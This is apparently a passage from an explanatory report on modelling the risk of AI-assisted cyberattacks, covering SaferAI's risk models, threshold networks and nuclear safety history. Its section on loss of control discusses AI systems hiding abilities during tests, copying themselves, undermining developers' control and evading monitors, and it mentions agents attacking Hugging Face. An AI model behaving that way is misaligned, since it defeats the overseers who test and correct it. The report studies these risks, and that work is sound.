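For each scenario, the analysts then divide the probability of success into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as gaining initial access to a network. They include a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. In the invented example, the 4 per cent could come from three stages with probabilities of 50, 40 and 20 per cent, each assuming the previous stage succeeded. If AI raises these to 56, 50 and 25 per cent, the attack succeeds 7 per cent of the time. That makes the whole attack 75 per cent more likely to work, although no stage has improved by more than ten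 percentage points.

Some stages have alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 30 and 20 per cent, an OR gate gives 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2), or 44 per cent. Sometimes trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The method adds a CHOICE gate for such cases, which here gives between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on how often attackers pick each route.

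Deciding how finely to divide an attack into stages is hard. Analysts can match narrow stages to specific tests more easily than broad stages. But experts estimating narrow stages may each have a different attack in mind, and multiplying their estimates can then describe an attack that none of them imagined. Murray and colleagues generally stop dividing a stage once an expert can estimate it. They also leave a stage whole if there are data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so.

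### The baseline and the indicators

To estimate the baseline, SaferAI used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. Many of the figures cover the previous two or three years. They are meant to describe a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. This assumption is roughly right, although OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve an eighth of the hacking benchmark Cybench in May 2024.

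One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches errors, the analysts sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and we don't know how large an error has to be before a reviewer notices it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who start from a finished set of numbers may also stay close to them.

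The next step was to find benchmarks that could serve as key risk indicators. SaferAI considered two dozen and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or because another AI model marked the answers. (When someone updates the marking model, old and new scores are no longer comparable.) For the first set of results it used two:

- Cybench, which also supplied the exercises for the earlier pilot, has 40 of them, all from hacking competitions.
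- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. An AI model has to find, exploit or repair each flaw. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the four lists, and asked a human expert to rank some of the tasks as a check.

Each factor in a risk model depends on only one of these benchmarks. The analysts generally used Cybench for stages that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and they used BountyBench for stages that involve flaws in working software. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive a person, although several of the scenarios depend on deception. The analysts also used the two benchmarks for stages that involve deception, assuming that an AI model good at hacking exercises is probably more capable in general.

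### From an expert's range to a distribution

The analysts chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked, as in the pilot, what value a factor would have if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI model could solve. Simulated experts answered for every scenario except ransomware against small companies.

The method paper defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, which clears up a question that confused experts in the earlier pilot. But the companion study rates an AI model by the hardest task it can complete in a single attempt. An AI model that succeeds at a task half the time has an even chance of passing, and if it passes, the risk model would treat it as reliable. This could overstate the risk, although a patient attacker can often try more than once.

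Suppose an expert's best guess for the probability of success is 7 per cent, and she is 80 per cent confident that the true value lies between 4 and 13 per cent. The software fits a distribution that peaks at 7 per cent and has about 80 per cent of its area between 4 and 13 per cent. For probabilities it uses beta distributions, which only cover values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction.

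The distribution that fits this expert's answers has a mean of about 8.4 per cent, which is higher than her best guess of 7 because her range extends further above 7 than below it. In the invented example, multiplying only the best guesses gives yearly damage of $29.6 million, but using 8.4 per cent instead of 7 raises it to about $35 million.

Numbers of attackers and dollar amounts can exceed 1, so for these the method uses a related family of distributions called PERT, whose mean follows the formula given earlier for quantities. If an expert is only 80 per cent confident in her range, the software has to extend the distribution beyond it, and the formula then uses the distribution's lowest and highest values instead of hers.

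In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. After many runs, the average result is the expected yearly damage, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are.

Using the same expert's estimates throughout a run can make a large difference. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and another expects 40, each with an 8 per cent chance. If each attacker makes one attempt, the first expert's figures give 0.2 successes a year and the second's give 3.2, for an average of 1.7. Averaging each factor separately would give 25 attackers with a 5 per cent chance, or 1.25 successes. This figure is lower because it ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also thinks each one is more likely to succeed.

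The resulting range reflects only uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not variation from year to year. It can support a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the expected yearly damage is above $1 billion". That doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance of losing more than $1 billion next year, since a rare disaster may account for most of the average. Murray and colleagues also think the method probably underestimates the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

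### What the nine risk models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" meant the best benchmark results in October 2025, and "saturated" meant an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the state-of-the-art level, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attackers' skill (1 to 5) | Type of attack | Expected damage with state-of-the-art AI |
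|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defrauding companies with deceptive messages | Higher (the largest increase) |
| 2 | Stealing data for extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing and selling login details | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading online services | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure facilities | Higher |
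| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure facilities | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage against government and defence | Lower |

The largest increase, for deceptive messages, is also the least connected to a test score. The simulated experts explained that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. That is plausible, but neither benchmark measures those skills, so the explanation rests on the experts' general knowledge of AI.

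The two decreases are also doubtful, because they came partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. Small reductions in several factors also compound, so an expert who reduces each of the four factors by 10 per cent lowers the total by 34 per cent. For ransomware against large companies, the probability of success rose, but lower estimates for other factors, including the ransom, brought the total down.

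At saturation, the estimates were again significantly higher. The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks in their reasoning. For sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, they thought that the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with the most sophisticated parts of an attack, but that a model able to solve every task in both benchmarks probably could. If they are right, the risk could stay almost level through several new AI models and then rise sharply.

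No single factor among the four explained the increases across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. This may change if AI agents take over more of the work. The increases also showed no clear pattern by attackers' skill, so the results don't support the common view that AI mainly helps beginners.

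SaferAI included pairs of similar scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. It found little sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the infrastructure scenarios, attackers did shift towards large facilities, but the number of successful attacks per year on those facilities grew less than the number on small ones.

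The estimates are very uncertain, and almost all of them became more uncertain as the AI became more capable. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, a minority of very high results pulled the average damage above more than three-quarters of the simulated results. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty across the nine risk models, so learning the exact value of one would still leave most of the uncertainty.

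The results also assume that attackers can use an AI model without any safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing recent jailbreaks, and suggest that later versions could multiply by the probability that attackers get full access. If half of the groups in the invented example got no help from AI, and the added damage fell in proportion, yearly damage would be about $18.8 million instead of $29.6 million.

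The nine estimates also do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. They leave out many kinds of attack, and the estimate for stolen login details includes damage from ransomware attacks by people who buy those details. Another risk model could count the same damage again.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which kinds of attack to prioritise. The errors do not cancel out in such comparisons, because they were not equal across scenarios. The narrow ranges caused the largest errors where the baseline was most lopsided. A security team could reasonably use the risk models to decide which stages of an attack to examine first, but not to conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

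### What happens when the benchmarks run out

The study's "state of the art" is now a year old. It is an AI model that solves 55 per cent of Cybench, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench, as OpenAI's o3 did. Cybench scores had been rising quickly, from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 20 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, so the saturated estimates are probably a better guide than the "state of the art" ones for attackers with full access to the best current AI.

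Experts have already estimated each factor at five levels, so in principle, when a new AI model comes out, an analyst only has to run the benchmarks, find the model's level and repeat the simulation. This works until an AI model solves the hardest task. Suppose the experts put an attack's probability of success at 9 per cent for an AI model that can solve this task. A later AI model that solves it in a tenth of the time, and also solves many harder tasks, will get the same estimate. Once an AI model has solved the hardest task, the estimate is at best a lower limit on the risk.

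Extending the scale is difficult because the BountyBench tasks are only ranked by difficulty, which doesn't show how much harder one task is than another. Cybench measures difficulty in minutes, so an analyst could at least guess what an exercise twice as long would imply.

The estimates can be misleading even before AI models reach the top score on both benchmarks. If they reach it on Cybench first, as the 2025 scores suggest they will, every factor that depends on Cybench will stop changing while those that depend on BountyBench continue to rise. All further increases in the simulated risk would then come from the BountyBench factors. A defender might wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving at the stages estimated from Cybench, because Cybench could no longer measure the improvement.

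Under SaferAI's rules, a saturated benchmark can't serve as an indicator and must be replaced with a harder one. Experts then have to re-estimate every factor that depended on the old benchmark. For a single risk model, this can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cyberattacks. Simulated experts could do it much faster, which makes it more important to find out whether their estimates are good.

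### Has a limit been crossed?

A regulator may care less about the exact damage than about whether it exceeds some limit. Many AI developers have set limits for cyber risk, but they often use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" that no program can evaluate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a Bayesian network around the limit. Its final node has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network calculates the probability of each from nodes for AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and how developers deploy their AI models.

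In a small invented example network, the regulator will act if there is more than a 20 per cent probability that AI-assisted phishing will cause over $1 billion a year in extra losses. There is a 60 per cent chance that AI can run such fraud reliably and a 50 per cent chance that companies will widely adopt a new defence. For simplicity, these two events are independent.

| AI can run the fraud | Defence widely adopted | Probability of this combination | Probability of crossing the limit | Product |
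|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| No | No | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The products add up to a probability of 0.162, so the regulator doesn't act. If a new test shows that AI can run the fraud, the probability rises to 0.25 and the regulator has to respond. It could restrict the AI model, but there is another option in the network, because the probability falls to 0.10 if companies adopt the defence.

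Jackson and colleagues describe other uses for the network. An analyst can vary one node at a time to see which matters most. In this example, the probability that losses exceed $1 billion is 0.25 if AI can run the fraud and 0.03 if it can't. It is 0.06 if companies have the defence and 0.26 if they don't, so the two nodes are about equally important. The analyst can also reason backwards from the outcome. If losses do exceed $1 billion, the probability that companies had failed to adopt the defence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

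The network can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30 per cent, and the analyst counts this as ten cases, three of them successful. Investigators then record 20 real attempts, two of which succeeded. The new estimate is (3 + 2) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 17 per cent. As more cases come in, the expert's opinion counts for less.

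SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but they differ in what their designers want to find out. SaferAI simplified its networks to estimate only how often the whole attack succeeds, and can't use them to calculate how success at one stage changes the odds at another. The networks also have no separate nodes for new defences, because Murray and colleagues expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Jackson and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs historical data, but SaferAI ran it on ranges estimated by experts, so the data requirement is not a strong reason to prefer one design over the other.

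The threshold network is the better choice for deciding whether to act and which action would bring the risk back under the limit. It is less useful for a company that wants to know how much it might lose. It also depends on a limit that can't be derived from statistics. Jackson and colleagues say that defining intolerable risk is a societal question, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks usually have little say in it.

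### Searching for hazards before measuring them

Both designs assume that somebody has already chosen the right scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how to find them. According to Jackson and colleagues, its framework sorts the features of an AI system into four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it can act on, such as a computer network or a bank account), and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors go through each group and ask what harm each feature could do and how the features might interact. They also ask what could go wrong because the system is bad at something, which a search for dangerous capabilities would miss. They then trace paths forwards from the features to possible harms, and backwards from the harms to the features that would make them possible.

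For each scenario, the assessor multiplies three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 gives 0.0018. The assessor reports only the band that contains this number, perhaps "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". A matrix with ten levels then combines the band with the severity of the harm. If the last probability were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the scenario would stay in the same band, so assessors who disagree by a factor of two or three can often still agree on the band.

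But bands can hide real changes. If the baseline in the invented example of extortion were $12 million, AI would raise it to about $44 million, and both figures would fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million. A matrix with bands this wide also has the weaknesses that Cox described. The three-part formula also leaves out how many people try, which in SaferAI's risk models can matter as much as their chance of success.

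This framework is best for finding what could go wrong and which scenarios deserve a closer look. Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and a company couldn't spend a month of expert time on each. But the company could first sort them into rough bands, then build detailed risk models only for those that might be severe.

SaferAI took the shortcut of starting from familiar attacks, and all nine of its scenarios begin with a human attacker. Murray and colleagues knew this might leave out new combinations, such as AI agents acting as the attackers, but thought the omission might be justified for the next 12 months because such cases were probably a small part of the total risk. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A search that started from what AI agents can do would have been more likely to include this attack, though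 one incident doesn't show that such attacks make up a large share of the damage.

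## What do the models miss when steps are linked and attackers adapt?

A risk model can go wrong by leaving out a kind of attacker, as SaferAI's did with AI agents. It can also include every step of an attack, with the right probability for each, and still give the wrong total because it treats the steps as unrelated.

### When one success predicts the next

Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or 3.1 per cent. Now suppose the attackers' AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at this kind of work. If it is good, each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and if it is bad, 10 per cent. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds far more often:

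(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 = 29.5 per cent

An analyst who checked each step separately would find no difference between the two cases, even though the second total is more than nine times the first.

Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities are linked in much this way. A model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it from detection, since both depend on programming skill. Yet most current risk models assume independence, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes a similar criticism of published work.

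Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. If the five steps were alternative routes and attackers needed only one to work, independence would give a 96.9 per cent chance of success. The good-or-bad AI model gives only 70.5 per cent, because the routes tend to fail together.

SaferAI deals with part of the problem by asking experts for the probability of each stage given that the earlier stages succeeded. If experts do this perfectly, multiplying their answers gives the right total. In the example, they would have to answer 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent, because each success makes it more likely that the AI model is good. Few people could make that adjustment by intuition. Murray and colleagues also leave out stages that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one. But they don't model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although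 they say more people could be expected to attack when attacks are more likely to work.

Analysts can represent such links with a shared hidden variable, such as whether the AI model is good or bad. In a Bayesian network, this variable would be a common parent of all five steps, so observing one step could change the probabilities of the others. If investigators saw the first step succeed, the probability that the AI model is good would rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

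A copula is a formula that links uncertain quantities without changing the probability of each one taken alone. In a Gaussian copula, for example, correlated values are drawn from bell curves, and these values determine which steps succeed. With a correlation of 0.8, two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed in 40 per cent of cases, instead of the 25 per cent expected if they were independent. This is useful when an analyst knows that two things rise together but not why. However, the analyst has to supply a correlation for every pair of parameters, and *n* parameters have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a model with ten parameters needs 45 correlations.

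| How the yes-or-no steps are linked | Numbers needed for 5 steps | Numbers needed for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 10 |
| One shared cause with two states | 11 | 21 |
| Gaussian copula | 15 | 55 |
| A separate probability for every combination | 31 | 1,023 |

SaferAI left copulas out of its cyber risk models for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra numbers may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. That is a fair objection to estimating 45 correlations, but leaving them out assumes they are all zero, which is probably a worse guess than a rough positive figure. An analyst can at least try a low and a high value for one shared cause and see how much the total changes.

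The most important shared cause may be the tests. SaferAI's nine risk models all rely on the same two benchmarks. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, all nine estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would matter more than any other parameter if analysts included it. For example, if there were a 10 per cent chance that the tests had missed enough ability to make damage ten times as high, expected damage in every scenario would be 1.9 times the original estimate. Adding more scenarios based on the same tests would not average out the error.

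### When each side responds to the other

Most risk models describe one likely path of attack against a fixed defence. Real attacks can last for weeks while both sides change tactics, and the usual methods of attack and defence change from month to month.

In the invented example below, criminals begin with 100 attacks a month, of which 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The first row is the static estimate. In the other rows, the number of attacks or their success rate changes after each month.

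| Monthly change in attacks | Monthly change in success rate | Damage over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $120 million |
| None | Down 20% | $47 million |
| Up 20% | Down 20% | $97 million |
| Up 30% | Down 20% | $150 million |

The static estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which side adapts faster. The monthly changes also affect each other. More attacks lead companies to buy better defences, and better defences lead some criminals to give up or choose other targets. A Bayesian network cannot represent this loop directly, because its arrows cannot lead back to where they started.

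An analyst can avoid this problem with a time-indexed network, which has a separate copy of each node for each period. Attacks in January affect defences in February, which affect attacks in March, and no arrow goes back in time. But such networks need many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities. If the level of attacks this month depends on last month's attacks, last month's defences and whether a new AI model has come out, the node needs eight. Adding recent arrests and ransom payments raises this to 32.

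The analyst can use the same 32 probabilities every month if attackers follow the same rule all year, but needs 384 if the rule changes monthly. Assuming a constant rule is hard to justify while AI is improving quickly, but nobody has the data to estimate 384 probabilities.

In their paper on risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues point out that nodes with only two states also leave out partial success, such as an attacker who steals some files before the defenders respond. Giving the node and its five parents three states each would raise the number of probabilities needed from 32 to 486. The noisy OR gate, a common shortcut, needs only one probability per parent because it assumes that each cause works independently. Ten parents then take ten numbers instead of 1,024, but the formula can't represent two causes that are especially dangerous together.

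Agent-based simulation replaces the network with simulated attackers and defenders who follow rules. For example, a criminal might attack again if the last ransom exceeded the cost of the attack, and a company might buy a defence after a competitor is hit. The rules produce the feedback, and a thousand criminals who follow the same rules need no more parameters than one. However, three kinds of criminal with five parameters each and two kinds of company with four each would require 23 numbers, most of which nobody has measured. The rules are also guesses, and whether unsuccessful criminals quit or move to easier targets could affect the results more than any of the 23 numbers.

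An easier alternative is to keep a static risk model and revise it often. Experts at the workshop doubted that the few people who build risk models and tests could keep up. Revising the numbers may also not be enough, because the model's structure can become outdated. The thresholds paper describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations. A model that treated human operators' time as the main limit on the number of attacks would have needed a different structure by the end of the year.

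### Is more detail worth it?

Analysts have reason to add more nodes to a risk model, both because steps are linked and because attackers change tactics. A detailed model can show which stage holds attackers back, and it lets reviewers challenge each assumption separately. When an expert gives one probability for a whole attack, nobody else can see the guesses about individual stages behind that number.

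The argument against dividing an attack into more stages is that errors multiply. If experts' estimates for each stage are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the overall estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2 for a three-stage attack and about 4 for a twelve-stage attack. If all the errors go in the same direction, those factors are about 3.4 and 130.

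Twelve stages would give as accurate a total as three only if the typical error per stage fell from a factor of 1.5 to 1.22 for independent errors, or to 1.11 for errors that all go the same way. That is a lot of improvement to expect when there are few data on any stage, even though narrower questions may well be easier to answer. Workshop participants doubted that greater complexity is justified at present. They saw a danger of false accuracy and thought that combining several weak sources of evidence could at least give the right order of magnitude.

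How finely to divide an attack into stages depends on what the estimate is for. A company deciding which defence to improve needs a probability for each stage, even a rough one. For estimating total damage, it makes more sense to divide the attack only where records or trials can inform the parts. An analyst can also ask experts for the probability of the whole attack and compare it with the product of the stages. If twelve stages multiply to 0.01 per cent and the experts say 5 per cent, the stages may be linked, or the model may omit a route the experts had in mind.

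### The scenarios left out

SaferAI's nine scenarios are less than 2 per cent of the roughly 560 possible combinations. They probably cover a much larger share of the risk, but nobody knows how large. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

A scenario can also omit routes, so analysts can add a "leak" probability for those that nobody has listed. In the earlier example of two independent routes, a leak of 10 per cent would raise the attacker's chance of success from 44 to about 50 per cent. SaferAI set its leak to zero for simplicity but acknowledged that it had not included every route.

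A sum over chosen scenarios therefore tends to understate the total risk, although overestimates within the scenarios can make it too high. Suppose the modelled scenarios add up to $4 billion a year and the estimates for them are sound. A regulator could conclude that the risk exceeds a limit of $3 billion, but not that it is below a limit of $10 billion, because the missing scenarios could make up the difference.

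Lower bounds are more useful for ranking safeguards than for supporting claims of safety, because the analyst only has to know which safeguard prevents more harm. If safeguard A prevents 40 per cent of the $4 billion in harm and safeguard B prevents 25 per cent, A is better by $600 million. The missing scenarios could still reverse the ranking. If they add another $6 billion, and B prevents a quarter of that while A prevents none, B prevents $2.5 billion in total and A only $1.6 billion. But a reversal requires both a large omission and a large difference in how the safeguards perform on it, whereas a large omission alone can undermine a claim of safety.

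History can sometimes provide an upper limit instead. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk of one can be. Thirty years without an attack of a certain size would put the yearly rate below about 10 per cent, using the earlier rule of three divided by the number of tests and counting each year as a test. This limit covers routes that nobody has thought of, but it applies to the years before the newest AI models existed.

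Analysts of cyber risk can use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which lets them reuse parts of each other's risk models and notice when a step is missing. The workshop found no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control. If one team divides a biological attack into six stages and another into fifteen, it may be hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or only about how to divide the attack. ATT&CK also has a limitation for cyber risk, because it was designed around human attackers rather than AI agents.

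### Loss of control

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. People might give up control passively, or an AI system might actively undermine it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was over within days, so it was at most a warning of loss of control.

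Murray and colleagues believe their method could be extended to loss of control, but their formula fits it badly. The formula starts with the number of human attackers, but in loss of control the AI system itself causes the harm. An analyst would have to count AI agents and their opportunities to escape control instead. There is also no baseline without AI to compare with. The severity is hard to express in dollars because the harm might never end.

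The probability of success is also hard to estimate. An AI system might be able to copy itself to another computer but never try, or try once in ten million tasks. Analysts therefore need to know its propensities, meaning how often and why it would use such abilities against its developer's wishes. A system that could undermine its developer's control might also be able to hide that ability during tests, so test results could become less reliable as the hazard grows. Because copies of the same AI model are likely to behave alike, a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.

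When the *Singapore Consensus* came out, experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The paper suggests estimating how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. Researchers could partly test this narrower question, for example by measuring how often a monitor catches an agent instructed to evade it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyses loss of control without probabilities. It uses a method from safety engineering to examine how control actions could go wrong at each phase of a system's life. For example, a shutdown might not happen because the AI system ranks its goals differently and applies only the control actions that suit that ranking. The method starts from control loops, which Bayesian networks can't represent directly, but it doesn't show which failure is most likely.

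In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close AI models are to the conditions for loss of control. They scored each model on three factors: misaligned motive (pursuing goals that differ from what people intend), the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The scores came from 29 tasks covering 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking and deception. They then multiplied the three factors, so a very capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero.

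To test the score, they put 13 models through 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and another AI model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. With only 13 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

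The score captured a difference that capability tests would have missed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evading the monitor. However, they built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor. The correlation therefore shows that short tests can predict behaviour in longer simulations of the same kinds of misconduct, but it can't show that either predicts a real loss of control. A better monitor than GPT-4.1 would also have changed the failure rates.

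Huang and colleagues present their score as a measure of proximity. It can't serve as a probability of harm because it doesn't refer to any period, number of deployed agents or amount of damage. Multiplying the averages also ignores how the factors are linked. Suppose a model has a harmful motive in 10 per cent of situations and could evade monitoring in 10 per cent. The two coincide in 1 per cent of situations if they are unrelated, but in 10 per cent if the model has the motive only when it could evade monitoring.

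## How can a risk model be checked before the event it predicts?

An insurer can check a flood risk model against flood records, but an analyst modeling a catastrophic AI-assisted attack has no such records, and only the catastrophe could supply them. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate such a model in the usual way, and that waiting until someone can would defeat its purpose. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem fifty years ago, and some accidents have since happened that can be compared with their predictions.

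### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

The first official estimate of the chance of a very large reactor accident came from a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, in 1957 the US government put the chance at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that no one would ever know the exact probability.

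The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), replaced the poll with a calculation. About 60 people worked on it for three years under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. They used event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They based the failure estimates on data about pumps, pipes and valves, and about mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. To take invented figures, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core melts in this way once in 100,000 reactor-years.

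Adding up all the routes gave a meltdown probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. It expected most meltdowns to kill nobody in the short term, and put the yearly chance of an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths at 1 in a million for all 100 reactors together.

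At the time, reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Dividing three by the number of tests, as the rule of three does, shows that this record could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. That limit is 300 times the team's estimate, so confidence in any lower rate had to come from the trees.

### What the reviewers attacked

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it understated their uncertainty. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. In the invented example,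 suppose one pipe break in ten comes from an earthquake that also destroys the emergency cooling. Pipe breaks would then lead to a core melt about once in 9,000 reactor-years instead of once in 100,000.

Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, the team had left out operators' ability to improvise, although improvisation had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the report was too hard to follow for outside experts to review it properly, and that its executive summary didn't emphasize the uncertainties enough.

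Even so, the reviewers judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the meltdown rate was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, agreed that the findings might be right but impossible to verify by measurement.

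In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) that withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and called the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. The NRC still let its staff use the study's method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate a system's absolute probability of failure without adequate data. The NRC's own history quotes a later official as saying that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

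### Three Mile Island and the record since

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control panel showed the valve as closed. Engineers had long concentrated on large, sudden losses of coolant. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than people had thought, and the accident involved both. The building around the reactor held in most of the radioactivity, as the study had predicted for accidents of this severity.

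In the history *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, Bartel (2016) notes that the study missed the accident's exact sequence of events. It had no scenario in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. It had also examined a reactor of a different design from the one in the accident. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of causes more strongly than it supported the completeness of its list of scenarios.

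It also cast some doubt on the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. American reactors had probably run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 2 per cent, or about 10 per cent at the top of its uncertainty range. But stopping the count just after an accident makes the record look worse than it is. No American power reactor has melted down since, so the total is now very roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. The study's rate gives about a 22 per cent chance of at least one meltdown over that period, so the record no longer looks surprising.

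One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is also compatible with many other rates. If the rate was constant, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 reactor-years. The rate probably changed, though, because the industry changed its plants and training after the accident. Half a century of operation therefore can't establish whether Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, was correct when he said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

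In 1990 the NRC published new estimates for five plants, with a range for each. It urged caution about rates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because the analysis might have left out some events. To confirm a rate that low from operating records alone, 100 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without an accident.

The worst accidents since then happened outside the United States. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, was a type the study had not covered. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 were boiling-water reactors, and the study had covered the American version of that type. If each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 8 trillion. But a single tsunami disabled their cooling, the kind of shared cause Lewis and colleagues had worried about.

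### A reactor has parts

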